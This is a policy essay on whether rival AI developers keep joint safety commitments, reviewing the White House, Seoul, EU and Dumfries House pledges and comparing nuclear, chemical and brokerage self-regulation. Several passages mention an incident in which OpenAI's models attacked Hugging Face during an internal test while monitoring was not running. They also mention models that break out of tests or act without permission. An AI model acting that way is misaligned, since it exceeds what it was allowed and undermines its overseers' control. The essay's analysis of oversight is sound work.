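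A practice is most likely to spread by imitation if it is cheap, visible and attractive to recruits. A long delay is expensive, and recruits may prefer to work for the company with the best model. Amodei doesn't rely on imitation alone. In November he proposed a law with mandatory safety thresholds and a waiting period before new models could help to build their successors, and he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by big technology companies as a complete solution. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that people cannot control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

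In November, Anthropic showed more restraint than its February policy called for. It delayed its next model without waiting for other developers to do the same, though its rivals were only months behind, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Google, by contrast, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage alone, but it does not show how Anthropic would behave if restraint meant losing its lead.

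### Who gains from a slower race

A slowdown that applies equally to everyone suits the leaders best, because it preserves their lead. Il Foglio calls Amodei's plan a classic attempt to raise rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a constraint and then asks the state to impose it on competitors. The American Conservative makes the familiar objection about the cost to newcomers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology firms have raised similar fears about the labs' request for an exemption from competition law.

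An agreement can be useful even when it serves the interests of those who sign it, though the objection has some merit. A leader that benefits from a rule has a reason to follow it. Rules that are expensive to comply with and do little for safety are a bigger concern for the public, since they would hurt newcomers without restraining the leaders. Anthropic's own 14-day wait does restrain a leader, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

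Followers would rather have rules that delay only frontier models than an equal slowdown, because a company slightly behind can use the time to catch up. Hassabis's proposal would exempt models below the frontier. Such exemptions might persuade followers to sign, but the more time followers gain, the less attractive the agreement becomes to the leaders. Musk's proposal, which holds back releases but not research, would also let a follower close the gap.

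It isn't always clear which company is leading. In September the commentator Alberto thought OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled so far ahead that others would struggle to catch them. By 18 November Google was claiming first place on a coding index with Gemini 4 Neon. This uncertainty could make agreement easier, because companies that don't know whether they will be ahead next year have more reason to accept a rule that treats leaders and followers fairly.

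Chip sellers earn money from every lab, so they lose sales if all the labs slow down together. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI* (2026) reports that he also thinks too much regulation could weaken the United States against China. Huang may well believe this, but Nvidia would benefit from the policy he recommends. Amodei's plan would also restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which gives chip sellers a second reason to dislike it. A slowdown need not ruin Nvidia's business, since safety work such as OpenAI's new monitoring also uses a lot of computing.

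Open-weight developers have the strongest reason to stay outside an agreement on releases. A closed lab can release a model to a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot take them back, so a cautious reviewer might never let it publish a frontier model. Hassabis would apply his tests to both open and closed frontier models, and give open-source representatives seats on the body's board. That might make the rules fairer, but open-weight developers would still be unable to withdraw a model after release.

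Open-weight developers could also profit from other companies' restraint, like the outsider who takes 10 from each lab in the illustration. How much they could gain depends on the length of the delay. If the best open models are about four months behind, as Mozilla estimates, customers who wait 30 days or six weeks for a new closed model will still find nothing better to download. If they had to wait a year or two, the time Amodei would like to gain for safety research, they probably would find something better. The leading American labs may therefore be able to keep a short delay among themselves, but a longer one would have to include open-weight developers, many of them in China.

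## What have rival developers already promised together, and did they keep it?

The leading American labs and their rivals have signed several joint promises since 2016, though the American labs have not yet agreed on even a short common delay. Researchers have checked some of these promises closely enough to show which kinds companies tend to keep.

The first joint promise came in September 2016, when Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with academics and campaign groups to discuss good practice. It resembled the shared external board that Hassabis had said he was trying to convene that year, except that it had no say over any member's projects. Members endorsed a list of broad tenets, such as ensuring that AI benefits as many people as possible. The tenets contained little that could be checked,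 and the Partnership had no inspectors and could not fine anyone.

### The White House commitments

The White House obtained more definite promises in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and pictures. They also promised to report publicly on what their models can do, to research risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

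The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then available. A company that stayed slightly behind the leader could therefore sign it and never release a model it covered. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and assigned nobody to check them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the original text, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team then settled the rest. Much of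 the disagreement arose because it is hard to judge how much a company must do to meet a commitment such as "protecting children".

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13. The scores also varied a lot from one commitment to another:

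| Commitment | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
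| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The paper also gives 17 percent for the security of model weights. The two figures seem to differ because Palantir has full marks in the paper's table but zero in the text. With either figure, model weight security had the worst score of any commitment.

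The score for labelling is inflated because many of the 14 companies with full marks made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. But the eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 percent, higher than the average for any other commitment. They had an industry standard to follow, and six of them sat on the steering committee of the coalition that maintains it.

### What the documents leave out

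Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did. A company may protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, because describing the protections would help a thief. It may also describe a good procedure that it does not follow. For instance, the public learned only after the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's monitoring had not been running during the tests.

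Wang and colleagues sometimes gave companies the benefit of the doubt. They awarded Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The companies judged themselves more leniently. Meta counted publishing facts about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce counted its payments to outsiders who find security flaws, without saying that the scheme covered its AI systems.

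The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly if it had never signed. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories directly about their promises, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she too found more progress on testing and labelling than on sharing information. Her article relied on what companies chose to tell her, so its agreement with the study is some reassurance about which commitments saw more progress, but not about practices the companies didn't disclose.

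### The Frontier Model Forum

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, the same month as the first White House signatures, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The Forum may deserve some of the credit, but its six members are also among the richest developers, had the most to publish, and all signed in the first round. Inflection, the only first-round signatory outside the Forum, scored 37 percent, but it is a weak comparison because it lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

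In practice the Forum writes technical reports on how to write and carry out a safety framework, which is a company's written policy for finding and managing severe risks. It also helps its members exchange information. Wang and colleagues gave seven companies a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, mostly because they were Forum members. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

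Outsiders cannot see how much the Forum's members tell one another. A lab that discovers a new way of tricking models into ignoring their safeguards has a good reason to warn its rivals, because criminals may be able to use the same trick against all of them. It has less reason to report that its own unreleased model is behaving badly. After the attack on Hugging Face, executives at other AI companies publicly demanded details from OpenAI. This suggests that they had not learned enough through private channels, though some of them may have worked for companies outside the Forum.

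The Forum cannot make a member delay a model, admit an inspector or pay a fine. Members can ignore its recommendations or leave.

### The thresholds agreed at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most demanding promise that rival developers have made together. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. Four more companies, including Nvidia, had joined by February 2025.

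Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. In it, the company would define thresholds, the levels of risk it considered intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

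On paper, this commitment is close to an oversight board's power to stop a model, but each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. A company may change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and may withhold commercially sensitive details. The text sets no penalty for missing the deadline or breaking a framework.

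Judging by an early copy of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ten of the first sixteen signatories had published a framework by early 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. By December 2025, METR listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise.

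The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, applied a stricter test: whether companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise by the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten of the first sixteen had not, including Meta and xAI, though both had published something. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. Their compiler told readers of an online forum not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take", in *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*. METR's count is the safer figure because whether a company has published a framework is a matter of fact.

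*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks published by late 2025 and found a median of about 18 percent. A company that copied its rivals' best practice in each area would score 54 percent, so most could improve a lot without developing new practices. According to the report, vague wording also makes it hard to determine whether companies have kept their commitments.

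*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that before an outside reviewer arrives, the company or a firm it hires should translate each commitment into controls, which are specific procedures that someone can check. A reviewer who cannot say whether a company "protects its weights" could, for example, check whether it logs everyone who opens the weight files. According to the paper, companies are likely to comply better with controls than with vague requirements because controls are easier to follow.

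*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post written at the time, welcomed the Seoul promise but noted that hardly anyone checked whether labs followed their existing safety plans. The writer was also disappointed that the text didn't mention internal deployment, since much of the risk might come from labs' own use of their models. That omission looks more serious now, after the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

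### A weaker promise to stop

Developers have stuck to their promise to publish better than their promise to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each signed the Seoul commitments, and Google had signed for DeepMind.

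The companies can point to the clause that lets them change their approach. But the Seoul text has no exception for a lab whose rival is ahead, so a framework with such an exception is hard to reconcile with a promise not to deploy. A rival's lead is also a weaker excuse than it would be if a company had made the promise alone, since the main American competitors signed the same text. Presumably, though, none of them could tell whether the others would stop.

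Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index does not cover OpenAI's pauses that summer or Anthropic's in November. Both companies paused some work after weakening their pledges to pause, so the wording of a pledge is an imperfect guide to what a lab will do.

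For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table sets some of their grades beside the overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025):

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
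|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Existential safety here means a company's plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. These are a panel's judgments, and they do not measure compliance with any single agreement, since Alibaba and DeepSeek signed neither the White House nor the Seoul text. The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigner and called for a pause in 2023. Small changes between the two editions mean little because the institute added two indicators.

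Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- over the months in which the company dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The grade could rise because it covers the whole document, and the big labs were writing fuller documents as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Anyone who judged the labs by the quality of their frameworks would have missed that the pledge to pause, the most demanding promise in them, was gone.

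The deadline was the summit in France, but more than a year later, in July 2026, the index's experts were still advising Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full safety framework.

### The European code

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that it complies with a law, the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models and requires their developers to identify the most serious risks and maintain a safety framework.

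About 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no big Chinese developer.

Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, but his statement did not single out the chapter on safety and security. xAI signed only that chapter, so it accepted, at least on paper, the part that matters most for common safeguards. Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* quotes xAI's objection that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that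 the copyright rules were an over-reach.

A company that refuses the code must still obey the law. Meta must show by other means that it complies, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. Companies that do not sign can expect stricter controls, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This gives companies a reason to sign that the Seoul text lacked, and a competitor gains much less by staying out than it would under a purely voluntary agreement.

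Developers had a year to prepare before anyone could enforce these rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office has also opened separate channels for whistleblowers and complaints, The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. Employees could use the whistleblower channel to reveal what a company's public documents omit.

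xAI would be an obvious place to start. A year after it promised to sign the safety chapter, the experts behind the Future of Life Institute's index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. They also found no procedure linking its risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. The AI Office can ask xAI for internal evidence that the experts could not see, and can order changes if there is none.

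Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the AI Office will use these powers against a large American company. The US government has criticised the code, and a fine could easily lead to a trade dispute. But the prospect of enforcement already seems to have had some effect, since Meta, which had not signed the code, and xAI were among the companies that published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached.

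### The Dumfries House Principles

The latest joint promise, the Dumfries House Principles, is much less exact. The Ditchley Foundation published the principles on 4 December 2026. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The work began in September at a meeting King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland.

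One of the ten principles calls for rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause severe or irreversible harm, according to ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026). Another keeps people responsible for decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them medical care or liberty. The document offers values to guide decisions and does not try to prescribe regulation, so it leaves open who would carry out the tests and what would happen to a model that failed them. None of the principles sets a deadline, whereas the White House and developers had already agreed deadlines for four commitments in their September 2026 accord. LaCasse also found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

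The Seoul text, by then two and a half years old, had been far more definite about thresholds and when to stop. The new principles had to satisfy universities, governments and civil society groups as well as the companies, and the King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". A text that so many people can accept is likely to be general. James Arroyo, the foundation's director, called it "the beginning not the end" in LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*, and governments may yet build something firmer on it. For now, a researcher who wanted to repeat the White House study with these principles would struggle to write the indicators.

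### Which promises companies kept

The difficulty of keeping each promise explains much of the record. Under the White House commitment on sharing information, all 16 companies got the point for joining a forum, because belonging to a consortium set up by the US government was enough. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, by giving its AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Similarly, most of the Seoul signatories published a framework, but the biggest labs later backed away from the more demanding promise to stop.

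But some promises that should have been easy to keep also scored badly. None of the 16 companies got the point for helping citizens understand AI, and only Google and Inflection got the one for empowering their trust and safety teams. These promises were so vague that companies may not have known what they had agreed to do. The scoring method may also have lowered the scores, since it is hard to find a document proving that a company has kept such a vague promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing what it has done about each commitment. Anthropic already keeps a web page of this kind.

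Specific wording did not ensure that companies kept the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on it, although a reward scheme is cheap for a large company. A zero for the security of weights might only mean that a company was being discreet, but a reward scheme has to be public to attract reports, so a zero here nearly always means that the company had not done what it promised. These companies had made the promise to the White House and lost nothing by ignoring it.

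## When have competitors in other industries policed one another?

In some other industries, companies lose something when they break promises to their competitors. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's power stations in 1979, and chemical companies adopted a common code of conduct ten years later. Brokerage firms pay for their own regulator, FINRA, which can put them out of business.

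| | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Chemical companies (Responsible Care, 1990s) | Brokers (FINRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Three Mile Island accident | Falling public trust after the Bhopal disaster | Law passed after the 1929 crash |
| Who belongs | Every US nuclear operator | Members of the main trade association | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public |
| Inspection | Visits by staff and rival operators' experts | Members assess themselves | Paid examiners |
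| Strongest penalty | Suspension | Expulsion, never used | Fines and expulsion |
| State power behind it | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Ordinary environmental law | Securities and Exchange Commission |

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the change that followed, draws on well over a hundred interviews. The operators were hostages in the sense that another serious accident could turn the public and the government against every nuclear plant in the country, so one operator's carelessness could ruin a company that ran its own reactors perfectly.

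The operators also had a direct financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all American reactors must help pay compensation after a serious accident at any of them. The blogger Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the operators realise they were insuring one another. In the earlier illustration of two labs, this shared liability corresponds to a large L, the loss each lab suffers from a disaster, whoever caused it.

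The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. All 22 organisations with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor belong to INPO, and their dues pay most of its budget of about $110 million. INPO visits each plant roughly every two years, alternating full reviews with smaller visits. A full review usually involves 18 to 25 people, some on loan from other operators. The reviewers examine maintenance, training and fire protection, and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and tells the company's chief executive the result in person.

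INPO keeps the scores from the public, arguing that plant staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could misuse the reports. It does share the scores with the operators' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and a poor result can raise a member's premiums. According to Devanney, a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

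Members must also tell INPO about accidents and equipment failures, within six business days in the most urgent cases. INPO then shares the lessons with its members, who must act on its most important recommendations. If a company fails to improve, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board of directors. INPO can eventually suspend the company's membership.

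INPO's board consists of its chief executive and the heads of member companies. Outsiders sit only on an advisory council, so the board has no independent members of the kind DeepMind's founders wanted. This may matter less than it would at a single company, because the other operators have reason to be strict with a member whose accident would cost them money.

### The plant where the operators slept

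The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of private pressure. INPO recalled in a later letter that inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984 and raised it with the owner's chief executive. INPO moved up its next evaluation, but the problems continued. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, according to Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that supervisors or inspectors had repeatedly caught control-room operators sleeping on the job, and that the NRC's chairman blamed sloppy management. *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, quotes INPO's president calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

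INPO's inspectors had noticed the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but INPO could not make the owner fix the plant, whereas the NRC could close it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, King and Lenox write that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. They borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's policy is now to make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a member has not reported itself.

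The NRC had faults of its own. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at least 62 plants, some of them for problems the NRC had declared resolved as early as 1978. Evidently the NRC could be slow to check repairs and still be useful to INPO, as long as operators believed it might close a plant.

Rees considers INPO a success, and the industry's record has improved. The typical American plant is now available to produce more than 93 percent of its possible output. INPO reports that long unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, but that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024. But every operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The NRC's rules, better equipment and the profit from a plant that seldom breaks down may also explain much of the improvement.

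After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for the oil industry. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any new organisation would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). In its final report, the commission called self-policing "an important supplement to government oversight", as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

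### A code without inspectors

Chemical companies also shared a reputation, because people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish one company from another. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a code called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies* that Congress was discussing new legislation on chemical accidents at around the same time, so the companies had a good reason to show that they could police themselves. Nash, in a chapter published by the US National Academies, finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public or government considers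 unsafe or untrustworthy.

The code contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Members had to work towards "ongoing reduction" of waste and could set their own targets. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. The AI developers that signed the Seoul commitments also choose their own thresholds.

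Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but had not expelled anyone by the time of the study.

To find out whether the code worked, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American manufacturers have to report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not they belong to a trade association. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit that year. By this measure, a company improved if its plants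 became cleaner relative to similar ones.

Companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members, but this result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. That stricter test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, as membership in the sample rose only from 130 to 160. The study therefore gives no sign that Responsible Care helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

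The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could truthfully advertise a large improvement without mentioning that companies outside the programme had done at least as well. The study did not measure accidents or injuries, on which the code may have had more effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

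*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses several ways such programmes fail. One is adverse selection, in which badly run companies join to hide among good ones. Another is moral hazard, in which companies make less effort once membership protects them. A trade association can also restore its members' reputation by advertising, which is usually cheaper than cleaning up. Nuclear operators were less able to rely on advertising because it would have been hard to restore their reputation that way after another meltdown.

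Responsible Care was already moving towards outside verification when King and Lenox published their study. The association later required independent auditors to certify its members instead of letting them grade themselves, which gave it firmer grounds for expelling a company that failed. But the auditors certify how a company manages safety and the environment, so a certificate does not prove that its emissions have fallen. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before certification was required, so they cannot show whether it made a difference.

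### The brokers' regulator

American brokers have regulated themselves under federal supervision since the late 1930s. Congress had created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after the crash of 1929, and in 1938 it allowed brokers' associations to register with the SEC and discipline their members. In 2007 the largest of these associations merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Most brokers are required to belong to FINRA, so they cannot simply leave if they dislike it.

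FINRA funds its operations from members' fees and receives no taxpayer money, according to its *Financial Reports and Policies*. Its board, which includes representatives of member firms and the public, approves all major financial decisions, according to its annual report (FINRA, 2026). The public's representatives must outnumber the industry's. Nevertheless, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually turn the board away from public priorities. FINRA must also file its proposed rules with the SEC, which provides a further check.

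In 2024 FINRA started 730 disciplinary cases and expelled four firms, according to its *Key Statistics*. It ordered firms and individuals to pay $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits, and another $24 million to customers they had harmed. FINRA does not count on fines when it sets its budget, and it does not base employees' pay on them, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. This reduces the temptation to punish firms for the money. FINRA can also make a firm change how it works. For example, it fined Revere Securities $800,000 and required the firm to hire an outside consultant to review its compliance, according to FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*.

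Critics think FINRA is still too gentle. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement head, has said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA can also label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn investors, but it did not use the label in its first year with this power. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 brokers that it thought should have received the label.

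Enforcement has been declining too. FINRA's disciplinary cases fell by 22 percent to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Brokers may be behaving better, although InvestmentNews links the fall to the Trump administration's retreat from regulation. If InvestmentNews is right, a government that loses interest in enforcement can also weaken the self-regulatory body it supervises. In April 2025 FINRA also approved a $50 million rebate to its members, citing its surplus for the previous year (FINRA, 2025). The rebate equals about two thirds of the fines and surrendered profits FINRA ordered in 2024. Returning a surplus is normal for a non-profit membership body, but it also shows that the firms FINRA punishes fund it.

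FINRA still does much more to police its members than Responsible Care did in the 1990s, even though its industry is far larger, with 639,723 registered representatives in 2025 (FINRA, 2026). It does not need brokers to trust one another or fear for a shared reputation, because they already risk expulsion.

### What AI labs have in common with these industries

Competitors seem most likely to police one another well when there are few of them, when one company's accident hurts the rest, and when inspectors can see what each company is doing. It also helps if companies cannot easily stay out and if a government agency can step in when the industry's own body fails. An industry may not need all of these conditions, since FINRA polices a very large number of members. Responsible Care had a shared reputation to protect, but it had no inspectors and companies could stay out. Three cases are too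 few to prove a rule, but they give some idea of what an AI body would need.

There are only five big American AI developers, compared with INPO's 22 members, so each would quickly notice if another stopped cooperating. The difficulty is the developers outside this group, many of them in China. INPO has had some success across borders. It runs a regional centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and the centre's members include two Chinese companies. But INPO says increasingly complex American export controls have limited what it can share abroad, and these controls would probably be a bigger obstacle for AI.

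An accident at one AI lab does not yet seem to hurt the others much. Anthropic's stock-market listing succeeded only four months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Customers who lose confidence in one lab can move to a competitor, which then benefits. This could change after a disaster that killed people, as it did for chemical companies after Bhopal. Congress could also act before any such disaster by requiring every frontier lab to contribute to compensation for a disaster caused by any of them, which would give each lab a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

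Competition makes inspection by rivals harder in AI than in nuclear power. Most nuclear utilities sold electricity in their own territory at regulated prices, so they lost little by showing a visiting engineer how they worked. King and Lenox mention this limited competition as one reason for INPO's success. Some utilities have since begun to compete, and INPO says they still share safety information. But AI labs sell similar products to the same customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic might see research worth billions of dollars to OpenAI. INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage, a rule that would be much harder to enforce among AI labs.

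The labs would therefore probably need full-time examiners, as FINRA has, or outside evaluators like those Amodei wants to embed. Examiners would be hard to find because so many people able to test frontier models work for the labs. Nguyen and colleagues recommend scholarships and stable careers to attract them, and rules to stop evaluation from becoming a stepping stone to a job at a lab. They also warn that any organization with access to every lab's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies.

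Even a good AI examiner would know less about what to look for than a nuclear inspector does. Engineers understand fairly well how a reactor can fail, and INPO has more than four decades of operating records. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. A certificate may be out of date once the developer changes the model, and labs still decide, release by release, what evaluators may see. The article recommends certifying a lab's procedures and monitoring them continuously instead of certifying a model once. That seems sensible for a technology that changes so fast, but Responsible Care also focused on procedures, and its members' emissions fell no faster than those of other companies. An AI body would also need to count bad outcomes, such as models that break out of tests or act without permission.

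Prompt reporting is the part of INPO's system that labs could copy most easily. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so a six-day reporting rule might have alerted other labs in time if OpenAI had considered the activity serious enough to report. If the body also published the number of incidents at each lab, researchers could compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies.

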